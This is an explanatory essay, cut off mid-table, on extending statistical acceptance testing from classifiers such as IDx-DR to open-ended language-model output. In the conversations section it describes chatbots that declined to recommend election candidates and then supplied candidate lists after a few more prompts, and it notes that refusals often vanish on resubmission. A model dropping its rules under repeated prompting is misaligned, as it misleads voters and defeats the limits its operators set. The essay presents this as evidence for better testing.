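# Can acceptance testing built for classifiers be extended to open-ended generated output?

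## What does an acceptance test for a classifier prove?

Acceptance testing is the last check on a product before it goes into use. A buyer, a regulator or the maker's own staff try the product on a sample of work and compare the result with a rule they wrote beforehand. Manufacturers test batches of goods this way, and armed forces test equipment. In machine learning, the practice is most settled for classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a few named classes, such as spam or not spam. People who know the right answers label a set of cases, the classifier sorts the same cases, and the testers count the disagreements.

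Many AI systems now generate output instead of sorting inputs into categories. A language model may answer a patient's question, summarise a contract or carry out a task on a computer. Such output is *open-ended*: nobody can list the possible outputs in advance, and often several quite different ones would do equally well. People disagree about whether acceptance tests for classifiers can be extended to it. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what such a test establishes for a classifier, and under what conditions.

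A system's *deployment population* is the set of inputs it will receive in use, together with how often it will receive each one. Its *failure rate* is the probability that its output is unacceptable for an input drawn from that population. An *acceptance criterion* is a rule, fixed before testing, for which results clear a system for use, and the *limit* is the highest failure rate the criterion allows. Testers cannot observe the failure rate directly, so they have to infer it from a sample.

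### Counting hits and misses

The sample has to be a *held-out set*, meaning test cases kept apart from everything the developers used to build or tune the system. A program can score perfectly on its own training cases by storing the answers. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, described this arrangement as a game between a learner, who wants to show that a classifier works, and a verifier, who needs convincing. The learner must commit to a classifier without knowing the test cases. Reusing the same cases or leaking them into training data would break this condition.

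Testers usually lay out the results in a table called a *confusion matrix*. The one below comes from a trial of IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) compared the program's output with expert readers' judgments for 819 people with diabetes. In the table, "disease" means retinopathy that is more than mild, or swelling at the centre of the retina.

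| | Program: disease detected | Program: disease not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers: disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Readers: no disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |
| Total | 238 | 581 | 819 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients whom the program flags, here 173 out of 198, or 87.4%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, here 556 out of 621, or 89.5%. Both are needed because a program that labeled everyone healthy would match the readers on 621 of the 819 patients, an accuracy of 76%, without finding any cases of disease.

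The table's columns show how often each of the program's results is correct, which is what a doctor wants to know about a particular patient. Of the 238 people whom the program flagged, 173 (73%) had the disease, and of the 581 whom it passed, 96% were free of it. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, these two percentages depend directly on how common the disease is. *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports them with the qualification that 24% of the patients had the disease. If only 10% had it, a flag would be correct slightly less than half the time, given the same sensitivity and specificity.

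Most classifiers compute a score and label a case positive when the score passes a cut-off. A lower cut-off detects more disease but causes more false alarms. A developer who could move the cut-off after seeing the test results could trade specificity for sensitivity, or the reverse, until the results looked good. The makers of IDx-DR set their cut-off before the trial began. The acceptance criterion also needs to be fixed in advance, because anyone who already knows the results can choose a criterion they meet.

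Manufacturers have to choose the acceptance criterion themselves, because statistics does not supply it. Shrestha, a consultant on submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tells them so in *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria* (2025) and suggests starting at 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. He found the same median criterion in the public summaries of AI devices that the FDA had let onto the market, where the median observed results were about 90% for sensitivity and 93% for specificity. These figures are rough, because he extracted them with a language model and checked only a random sample by hand. They do suggest that manufacturers set the criterion some way below the performance they expect, and the uncertainty of results from small samples gives them a good reason to.

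### Putting the burden of proof on the system

Suppose the limit on a system's failure rate is 5%, and the system fails on 3 of 100 test cases. The observed rate is below the limit, but a system whose true rate is 6% would do at least this well about one time in seven. To allow for such luck, statisticians state a *null hypothesis*, the claim that stands unless the data make it implausible. For an acceptance test, the cautious choice is that the system's failure rate is at or above the limit. The testers accept the system only if the data would be very unlikely under that claim.

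Two mistakes are then possible. *False acceptance* (a Type I error) means passing a system whose failure rate is above the limit. *False rejection* (a Type II error) means failing one whose rate is below the limit. The *power* of the test is the probability that a system with a given, satisfactory failure rate will pass.

The terms "Type I error" and "Type II error" can mislead, because their meanings swap when the null hypothesis does. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for US military testers, points out that factory inspectors traditionally presume a batch is good until the sample counts against it. For them, a Type I error is rejecting a good batch, a risk that falls on the producer. Military testers have traditionally presumed that a system falls short of the requirement, so their Type I error is accepting a system that does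 fall short, a risk that falls on the buyer. Naming the errors by their consequences avoids this confusion.

If the test cases are independent draws from the deployment population, each is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "failure" with probability p. The number of failures in n cases then follows the binomial distribution. Under a rule that clears the system when it fails at most c times, the probability of passing is

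P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n cases are the failures. This probability falls as p rises. Among all the unacceptable systems, then, the one most likely to slip through is the one sitting exactly at the limit, and a tester who controls the risk there has controlled it everywhere above.

Suppose the limit is 5% and the tolerated risk of false acceptance is also 5%. If the rule allows no failures, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)ⁿ. A system at the limit gets through 58 cases without a failure with probability 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%, which is slightly too high. With 59 cases the probability is 4.8%, so 59 cases without a failure suffice. Allowing one failure requires 93 cases, and each further failure allowed adds about thirty more.

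| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | … if it is 2% | … if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 55% | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 63% | 93% |

All four rules protect the user about equally well, but they differ in how often they reject a good developer's system. The 59-case test rejects a system that fails 1% of the time, a fifth of the limit, in 45% of attempts. Truett gives a similar example with a limit of 10%, 50 cases and two failures allowed, where a system that fails 5% of the time has only a 54% chance of passing. He recommends setting two performance levels before choosing the sample size, one that ought to pass and one that ought to fail. With only one level, he notes, the probabilities that a system exactly at the requirement passes or fails sum to one, so lowering the buyer's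 risk raises the producer's by the same amount.

The German nuclear safety institute GRS brought the same calculation into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s as the Wilks method, according to *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019). An analyst runs a computer model of a reactor 59 times with randomly varied inputs and can then say with 95% confidence that the largest result exceeds at least 95% of all the results the model would give.

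Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, objected that the procedure is not repeatable. They simulated a thousand sets of 59 runs from a single distribution, and the largest value in a set ranged from 22 to 132. They proposed instead counting the runs that stay within the safety limit, which is essentially the test used for classifiers. But counting does not make the results of a small sample stable, so two laboratories that independently apply the 59-case test to the same system, with a true failure rate of 1%, will reach opposite verdicts about half the time.

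The 5% risk is the chance that a system at the limit would pass, not the chance that a system that has passed is above the limit. If developers submitted a hundred systems, of which ninety fail 6% of the time and ten fail 1% of the time, the 59-case test would clear two or three of the ninety and five or six of the ten. Roughly 30% of the cleared systems would then be above the limit. As with the flagged patients, that share depends on the mix of systems submitted.

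### The exact bound and the rule of three

A tester can report an upper bound on the failure rate instead of only a pass or fail. The exact version goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934. Given k failures in n cases, the bound is the largest failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is at least 5%. The tester rejects any higher rate because it would make so few failures too unlikely. Langford proves that a bound computed this way is at or above the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever the classifier and the distribution of cases.

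A system passes the test exactly when the upper bound on its failure rate does not exceed the limit. If the limit is 5%, one failure in 93 cases is a pass, because the bound is just under 5%. With one failure in 59 cases, the bound is 7.8% and the system does not pass, even though its observed failure rate is 1.7%.

Many published evaluations use a shortcut based on the central limit theorem, which treats the observed rate as if it followed a bell curve. The shortcut breaks down when the sample contains no failures, which is when acceptance testing most relies on it. The estimated spread is then zero and so is the width of the interval, so ten clean cases would appear to prove that a system is perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals on simulated test sets whose true rates they knew. With 100 cases, intervals that should have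 contained the true rate 95% of the time contained it 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger for smaller sets.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation, for everyday error bars because they find the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide in practice. For an acceptance criterion, the extra width is worth having. A one-sided Wilson bound would clear a system against a 5% error limit after 52 cases without an error, but a system with a true error rate of 5% has a 6.9% chance of producing that result. The test would therefore exceed the risk a tester had promised if that promise was to accept such a system no more than 5% of the time.

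When there are no failures the exact bound simplifies so far that one can work it out in the head. The bound p is the rate at which a clean run of n cases has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm under study. Since 1 − p is never larger than e⁻ᵖ, the bound is at most ln(20)/n, or about 2.996/n. Rounding up gives the *rule of three*: if n cases produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 59 cases, the rule gives a bound of 5.1% and the exact formula gives 4.95%. To show a failure rate below 1%, the rule requires 300 cases and the exact formula requires 299.

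Drug regulators rely on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance under which companies use it to calculate an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that nobody in the trials experienced. The rule's origin is obscure, and its first discussion in the medical literature dates from 1975.

Pál and Makai point out that the same 59 clean runs justify both 95% confidence in a failure rate below 5% and 70% confidence in a rate below 2%. They also propose trying out any statistical method used in safety work on a device in which 1% of the possible states violate a safety limit. Fifty-nine random runs on this device would find no violation 55% of the time, the same figure given above for the chance that a good system passes. Whether that pass rate is too low for the developer or too high for the public depends on how much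 harm a failure does.

### The IDx-DR trial

The trial behind the confusion matrix is a good historical model of the whole procedure, partly because it led to a decision. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine allowed to give a result without a clinician reading the image. IDx, which made the program, paid for the study, and the investigators settled the endpoints and statistical tests with input from the FDA.

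Between January and July 2017, the investigators enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Staff at the practices, none of whom had photographed an eye before, took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then imaged the same patients with better equipment, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images without seeing the program's output. An outside contractor locked the software and denied the company access to it and to the results until the data were final. Of the 900 participants, 892 completed the procedures and 819 had both a usable grade and a usable output.

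Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% interval, 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (95% interval, 88.3% to 92.7%). These figures differ slightly from the raw shares in the table because they come from a regression model that the investigators specified in advance. They write that the results "exceeded all pre-specified superiority endpoints", which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

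The whole interval for specificity lies above its endpoint, but the interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, well below the 85% endpoint. If the null hypothesis had been "sensitivity is below 85%", the trial would have failed to reject it. A program with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would catch 173 or more of 198 cases about one time in five, and a test is supposed to rule out results that chance produces that often.

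According to the methods section, the null hypotheses were a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The figures of 85% and 82.5% were the alternatives. The investigators chose the study size so that a program performing at those levels would have at least an 85% chance of passing. Each test carried a 2.5% risk of false acceptance, and success required rejecting both null hypotheses. The lower end of the sensitivity interval is well above 75%, so the trial succeeded by its own rule.

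"Exceeded" therefore covers two different facts about sensitivity. The best estimate was above 85%, but at the stated level of confidence the data established only that sensitivity is above 75%, or above roughly 82% going by the interval. On a plain binomial count, detecting 161 of 198 cases (81%) would have been enough to reject a null of 75%, while rejecting a null of 85% would have taken about 179 (90%). The FDA's decision summary, reprinted in *IDx-DR* by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, lists 85% and 82.5% as "performance thresholds" and does not mention the lower figures in its account of the endpoints, so someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that the trial had proved more than it did.

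The result still held up in a worst case, in which Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the program had been wrong about all 40 participants without a completed expert grade. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, still above the null value of 75%. Even 75% was not a low bar, since they cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. The trial used both of the numbers that Truett asks for, a level that ought to fail and a level that ought to pass, and the confusion comes from reporting the result against the level that ought to pass.

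### What the test takes for granted

The binomial arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it applies only under certain conditions. IDx-DR met most of them, with some effort.

The system must choose its output from a fixed list. IDx-DR can return three results: disease detected, disease not detected, or image quality insufficient. The investigators could therefore decide before the trial how to score every possible pairing of output and truth, and the scoring afterwards took no judgement. They still had to choose how to count "insufficient quality" results. The program returned this result for 33 people whom the experts had graded, ten of whom had the disease, and the investigators reported these people separately instead of counting them as errors. If they had counted the ten as missed cases, the raw sensitivity would have been 83%. Their choice is defensible because the instructions for use send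 such patients to a specialist, and they disclosed it.

Each case also needs one correct label. For IDx-DR, three experienced readers graded every set of photographs, and the majority grade became the label. But the label still depended on the imaging method. A second method, which measures the thickness of the retina, showed swelling at its centre in 19 people, only six of whom the readers had identified from the photographs. Adding that method to the definition of disease lowered the estimated sensitivity from 87.2% to 85.9%. The calculation assumes that every label is correct, so labelling errors carry over into the failure count.

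The cases must also be independent draws from the deployment population. Langford calls independent sampling from the underlying distribution the "only unverifiable assumption" in his framework, and all his other results depend on it. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, ten points more than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference standard, less skilled photographers and a less selective choice of patients. A test on the laboratory set would have given a valid bound, but for a population that no clinic will see. The trial itself did not sample entirely at random. The investigators recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough disease, and they corrected the specificity estimate for this. Two photographs of the same patient are also not independent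 cases, and the FDA's conditions for devices of this type forbid treating them as independent without justification.

A bound applies only to the fixed function from inputs to outputs that was tested, so the system in use must be the same as the one tested. When operators imaged 24 people ten times each, IDx-DR gave 23 of them the same result every time, so in practice it was close to a fixed function. For later changes to the software, the FDA accepted a protocol that defines how large a change requires a new submission. The manufacturer did submit a revised version, and Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that in 2022 the manufacturer retested it on stored data from the original trial and reported a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%.

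Finally, a test can estimate a failure rate well only if failures are frequent enough. The trial recorded 25 missed cases and 65 false alarms, enough to estimate both rates to within a few points. But the photographs identified only 38 people with the most urgent condition, disease that threatened their sight. The program caught 37 of them, and the confidence interval runs from 86.2% to 99.9%, which is compatible with missing one such patient in seven or one in a thousand. To show that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, by the rule of three, a test needs about 3,000 cases even if none of them fail.

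## Which parts of the test fail when the output is free text?

Suppose a clinic wants to use the IDx-DR investigators' method to test a language model that answers patients' written questions. The clinic can still collect questions that the developer has never seen and fix an acceptance criterion beforehand. But two of the classifier test's conditions fail, because nobody can list all the answers the model might give, and many of the questions have no single correct answer to use as a label. Two other conditions are harder to meet. The model may answer the same question differently each time, so it is not a fixed function, and testers can easily gather outputs that are not independent of one another. The binomial calculation still works once a grader marks each output as acceptable or unacceptable, but its result holds only for that grader and that population of inputs.

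### No list of outputs and no answer key

A confusion matrix needs a fixed list of classes, which free text doesn't have. Graders can mark each answer acceptable or unacceptable, but those two totals give only a failure rate, not sensitivity or specificity. Testers can still build a matrix for a narrow question, for instance by comparing the requests an assistant should have refused with those it did refuse. That matrix doesn't measure the quality of the answers the assistant gave.

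Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. They call a mechanism that decides whether a program's output is correct a *test oracle*, and the lack of a workable one the *oracle problem* (see the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, 2026). For a classifier, the labels are the oracle. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) lists four properties of language models that undermine this oracle: their outputs are open-ended, one input may have several valid outputs, the outputs depend heavily on context, and they vary from run to run. He adds that human labellers may not even agree on what a correct answer looks like. Test inputs are easy to find because text is plentiful, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes a testing tool.

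Without an answer key, grading also has to wait until the system has answered. The IDx-DR labels did not depend on the program's output, so they could be reused to test a later version. A grade applies only to one particular output, so a new version needs new grades. The grading rule must also cover answers its writers did not foresee. Rubrics, which are written lists of grading criteria, are an attempt to supply such a rule.

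How badly the answer key fails depends on the task. A chatbot can phrase a voter registration deadline in many ways, but the date is either right or wrong. Terragni notes that code can be checked by compiling it and running its tests. Advice and summaries are much harder to check.

*Metamorphic testing* partly avoids the problem by checking a relation between outputs instead of any single output. For example, if a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning, the answer should stay the same. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) tried this on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. According to Terragni, they implemented 36 relations and ran about 560,000 tests, with an average failure rate of 18%. They examined 937 of the violations by hand and found that about 62% were real faults.

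The method also misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. Cho and colleagues compared the relations with ordinary labels and found that in about 27% of all groups of related inputs, the original answer was wrong but the relation did not reveal it. In another 11%, the relation exposed a fault that the label on the original answer had missed. The share of violated relations can therefore be higher or lower than the true failure rate, so an acceptance criterion cannot substitute it for that rate. Terragni recommends the method for detecting drift after a change to the model or its instructions, which suits it better. Cho and colleagues present their comparison as a confusion matrix, but it compares the verdicts of two oracles, the relations and the labels. For free text, a confusion matrix is most useful for checking the graders.

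### Generators that have something to match

Some generative systems have a correct distribution of outputs but no correct individual outputs. Particle physicists, for example, train fast generators to replace slow simulations of collisions. Because no single simulated collision is right or wrong, they check whether a large set of them has the same statistical make-up as a set from the trusted simulation. Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025), in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, treat this comparison as a *goodness-of-fit* problem, the standard statistical question of whether a model adequately describes a set of data.

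Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, use a method called the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM), which physicists first built to look for unknown phenomena in collider data. The testers take a large sample from the trusted source and a smaller one from the generator, and train a classifier to tell them apart. From the two samples, the classifier learns an estimate of

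f(x) = log [q(x) / p_R(x)],

where p_R is the reference density and q is the generator's density. The estimate is near zero wherever the two agree. A likelihood-ratio formula condenses it into one number that measures the total discrepancy. To learn how large that number gets by chance, the testers repeat the procedure with fresh reference samples in place of the generated ones. They reject the generator if its discrepancy would be too improbable under the null hypothesis that both samples come from the reference distribution, with the level of improbability fixed in advance.

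Cappelli and colleagues applied this to FlowSim, which generates jets, the sprays of particles from proton collisions. Sixteen quantities describe each jet, and the reference sample held a million jets. With 10,000 generated jets, the median discrepancy was 1.0 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. It rose to 3.8 with 50,000 jets and 11.8 with 200,000.

The generator was the same throughout, so the test did not fully establish that it was good. As with Truett's factory inspectors, the null hypothesis is that the product is good, so almost anything will pass if the sample is small enough. Cappelli and colleagues instead use the result to limit how many events physicists can generate before the flaws become apparent, which gives a usable acceptance criterion without a grader. For FlowSim, the limit is about 10,000 events if the discrepancy must stay below one standard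 deviation and about 40,000 if it may reach three.

They write that the approach extends to any generative model that defines a probability density. A language model does, since it assigns a probability to every possible text. But a text assistant has no reference to be compared with, because there is no distribution of right answers to sample from. Answers written by people could serve as the reference only if the goal were to sound like those people. The test would pass an assistant that made their mistakes as often as they did and fail one that gave better answers.

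### Defining the failure rate

For a text assistant, then, graders have to judge the outputs one at a time. Let X be an input drawn at random from the deployment population. Given X, the system draws an output Y at random, and a grader gives it a score s(X, Y), which is 1 if the output is unacceptable and 0 if it is acceptable. Each particular prompt x, meaning a text that a user might send, has its own failure probability

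q(x) = P(s(x, Y) = 1, given X = x),

and the failure rate is the average of these probabilities over the population:

p = E[s(X, Y)] = E[q(X)].

Suppose the testers draw n prompts independently and take one output for each. Each prompt and its output then amount to a single random draw that fails with probability p, however much q varies from prompt to prompt, so the number of failures follows the binomial distribution exactly. Despite the randomness of the output, everything in the classifier test that depends on that distribution still applies: the 59-case rule, the exact bound and the rule of three.

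But p depends on the grader and the population as well as the system. Kaur (2026) makes this point about tests for harmful output in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A measured harm rate depends on the model, how testers tried to provoke harm, the scoring rule, the threat they had in mind and how they sampled. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. For instance, a stricter grader who flags borderline answers produces a higher rate.

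The scoring rule can determine whether generated answers pass an acceptance test. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports results from Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit that had researchers put common voter questions to seven AI services before the November 2026 midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Sampling error aside, these answers would fail a 10% error limit if every outdated or inaccurate answer counted as an error, but would pass if only potentially misleading answers counted.

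The result depends as much on who asks the questions. When the researchers asked the same voting questions in Spanish and English, 32% of the Spanish responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% of the English ones. If one voter in ten asks in Spanish, the combined rate is about 16%, and if half do, it is 23%.

### Two systems with the same average

Systems with the same failure rate can also behave very differently. The table compares two invented systems with the same chance of passing any test that takes one output per prompt.

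| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of failure | Every prompt, 2% of the time | 2% of prompts, every time |
| Failure rate p | 2% | 2% |
| Failure probability for a typical prompt | 2% | 0% |
| Failure probability for the worst prompt | 2% | 100% |
| Chance of at least one failure in ten tries at a random prompt | 18% | 2% |

If System A gives a bad answer, asking again will almost always produce a good one. With System B, some users get a bad answer however often they ask, though a developer who finds the failing prompts can work on them directly. The comparison changes when the user wants the failure, such as instructions the system should refuse to give. A user who keeps asking System A will eventually get them, with an 87% chance of success within a hundred tries.

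In practice, a model sometimes refuses a prompt on one run and answers it on another. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, sent 401 multiple-choice prompts about safety and social bias to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant. They used both ChatGPT's web page and OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs call the model, with and without web search, and ran each combination three times. The chosen answer changed between runs on 6% to 15% of the prompts without search and on 8% to 21% with it. The model refused only six times in 4,812 responses, too few to estimate a rate, but most of those refusals did not recur when the researchers repeated the prompt. The researchers argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by resubmitting the question.

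*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) calls it a sampling error to treat a single output as representative of its prompt. This criticism is right for estimates of q(x), the failure rate on one prompt, because it takes 59 clean outputs to show that a prompt fails less than 5% of the time. It does not apply to the average failure rate p, for which one output per prompt is enough. A random sample cannot bound the failure rate of the worst prompt, because a prompt outside the sample might fail every time.

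Whether the average is enough to accept a system depends on the use. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by Princeton researchers on draft US guidelines for testing language models, calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient". The researchers base this on more than 500 test runs of 14 models, scored on twelve measures of reliability. An acceptance criterion can also require consistency, but testers then have to collect several outputs for each prompt and count them properly.

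### What repeated outputs are worth

Outputs are cheap and realistic prompts are scarce, so testers are tempted to collect several outputs for each prompt and count them all. Outputs to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, however, because some prompts are harder than others. The *within-prompt correlation* ρ measures how strongly:

ρ = Var(q(X)) / [p(1 − p)].

It is 0 for System A, where each output is independent of the others, and 1 for System B, where the first output to a prompt determines all the rest.

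Suppose testers take m outputs for one prompt. The variance of the number of failures has m terms for the separate outputs, each equal to p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) terms for the pairs, each equal to ρ·p(1 − p). Adding them up gives

m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this formula for repeated attempts at a problem. The factor in square brackets is called the *design effect*, and dividing the number of outputs by it gives the number of independent outputs that would estimate p equally well. For 500 prompts with 4 outputs each and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, so the 2,000 outputs are equivalent to about 714 independent ones. Taking 20 outputs per prompt would raise that only to about 806, and no number of outputs per prompt would raise it above 500/0.6, or about 833. Using 2,000 different prompts with one output each would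 give 2,000 independent outputs.

Repeated outputs for the same prompt or item can be correlated enough to make the effective sample size much smaller than the number of outputs. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, found a correlation of 0.258 between outputs from the same prompt. With 20 outputs per prompt, its 2,400 outputs were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same item ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten ratings were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

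The argument entered language-model testing largely through Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. He splits each score into the question's own average and a random part that changes from answer to answer. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the overall average is

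(variance between questions + average variance within questions / K) / n.

Extra answers per question shrink only the second term. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and adding more can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Pooling all the answers as if they were independent is invalid, so he recommends averaging the answers to each question, then computing the uncertainty from those averages.

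Questions can be clustered too. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, DROP was only about as precise as a test with a ninth as many independent questions.

These formulas describe the spread of an estimate, and they are hard to apply to a test without failures, which is the case that matters most for acceptance. If all 2,000 outputs are acceptable, the data contain no information about the correlation. Treating the outputs as independent would give a bound of 0.15% by the rule of three, and using the assumed correlation of 0.6 would give roughly 0.42%. A safer method is to count a prompt as failed if any of its four outputs fails. The 500 prompts are independent, so the bound is 0.6% whatever the correlation is.

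The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the same framework in February 2026. Its *New Report*, a summary of NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in a test set, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Acceptance requires generalized accuracy, which has wider error bars because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when the data do not show that either is better in general.

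NIST analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks with *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate the difficulty of each question and separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one of word problems about small tables and the other of logical arguments to check. They answered each table problem more consistently from run to run than each logic problem, but their results varied more from one table problem to the next. The table problems were therefore closer to System B and the logic problems to System A.

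According to NIST, mixed models give narrower error bars than simple averages but depend on more assumptions about the data. This trade-off is less attractive for acceptance testing than for research, because a wrong assumption could raise the risk of false acceptance above the level the testers promised. A simple average over independently drawn questions already gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy.

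### Conversations

So far each prompt has been a separate draw. In a conversation, what the user writes next depends on what the system has just written. Recorded conversations with an older model are therefore a poor held-out set for a new one, because the users were replying to the older model's answers. Encarnación and colleagues point out that most benchmarks avoid this problem by testing single questions.

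The mathematics still works if the whole conversation is the unit. X is then the user and the situation before the first message, Y is the complete transcript, and s is a grade of the whole. Fifty-nine independently drawn conversations without a failure justify the usual conclusion, but 59 messages from six conversations do not. The limit on the failure rate also has to apply to conversations. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of failure, about 40% of conversations with fifty replies would contain at least one failure. A person or program has to play the user, so the result holds for users who behave the same way.

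The result of a free-text test can depend on whether it grades single answers or whole conversations. Before the 2026 midterms, reporters for the US broadcaster NPR posed as three different New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*; summarised in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*). Every chatbot declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including the remark that the user was in a hurry, four of the five supplied lists of candidates to two of the three invented voters. If the rule was that a chatbot must not recommend candidates, a test that graded only first answers would have recorded no failures in 15 conversations, while a test that graded whole conversations would have recorded 8.

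OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of a September sample of US conversations with its model Claude. Both replies concern the deployment population, and they are somewhat persuasive if the question is how often Claude or ChatGPT fails overall. Even if Claude failed in every such conversation, its overall failure rate would rise by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. An overall rate is therefore nearly useless to an election official, who would need a test whose population is conversations about voting.

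### The configuration that people use

The same news story described a dispute over whether the researchers had tested the right system. According to Gardner, Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that the researchers had collected part of their data through its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Bot Mutiny reports that the nonprofit said it had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable.

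Anthropic's objection is sound in principle. A chatbot consists of a model, hidden instructions, search tools, filters and settings, and a bound applies only to the combination that produced the outputs. One setting, the *temperature*, controls how random the choice of words is, and testers sometimes lower it to get steadier results. Miller advises against this and gives an example with true-or-false questions in which lowering the temperature to zero raises the average score from 67% to 75%. A system tested that way and then used at its normal temperature would fail about 33% of the time, not the 25% found in testing.

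The comparison by Encarnación and colleagues gives some idea of how much the interface alone can affect results. On the safety questions, the OpenAI model was right 88.5% of the time through the API and 85.9% through the web page. With web search on, it was right 80.6% of the time through the API and 84.4% through the web page. Differences of three or four points could easily decide whether a system meets a 5% limit, and a tester cannot correct for them with a fixed allowance because they went in both directions.

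The differences Encarnación and colleagues found between the API and the web page are much too small to turn an error rate of one in three into a good one. The nonprofit's figure for Claude would be seriously misleading only if the gap were far larger, and the nonprofit's own comparison found no such gap. The Encarnación results are only indirect evidence, because they come from a different company's model answering multiple-choice questions, and Claude's safeguards may change its answers about elections more than an interface usually does. Testing through the web page from the start would have avoided this argument, at least until the model or website was next updated. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve how it handles requests for voting advice, so a new test would be needed to show how the current version behaves.

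## How do rubrics turn free text into a verdict?

A rubric gives graders the same written criteria, which split the judgment of a text into several smaller questions, and a formula combines the results into a verdict. Graders who rely on overall impressions may look for different things, and may not be able to explain afterwards why an answer failed.

### Grading one answer

Suppose a patient has taken ibuprofen for two weeks for back pain. Her stools have turned black, and she asks a clinic's assistant what she can take for it. Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, which can turn stools black, so she should see a doctor the same day. The assistant explains the possible bleeding in plain words, tells her to stop the ibuprofen, asks whether she takes blood thinners, and advises her to book an appointment in the next few weeks. The clinic's doctors wrote six criteria for this question before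 they saw any answer.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get medical care the same day | +10 | No | 0 |
| Explains that black stools can be a sign of bleeding | +8 | Yes | 8 |
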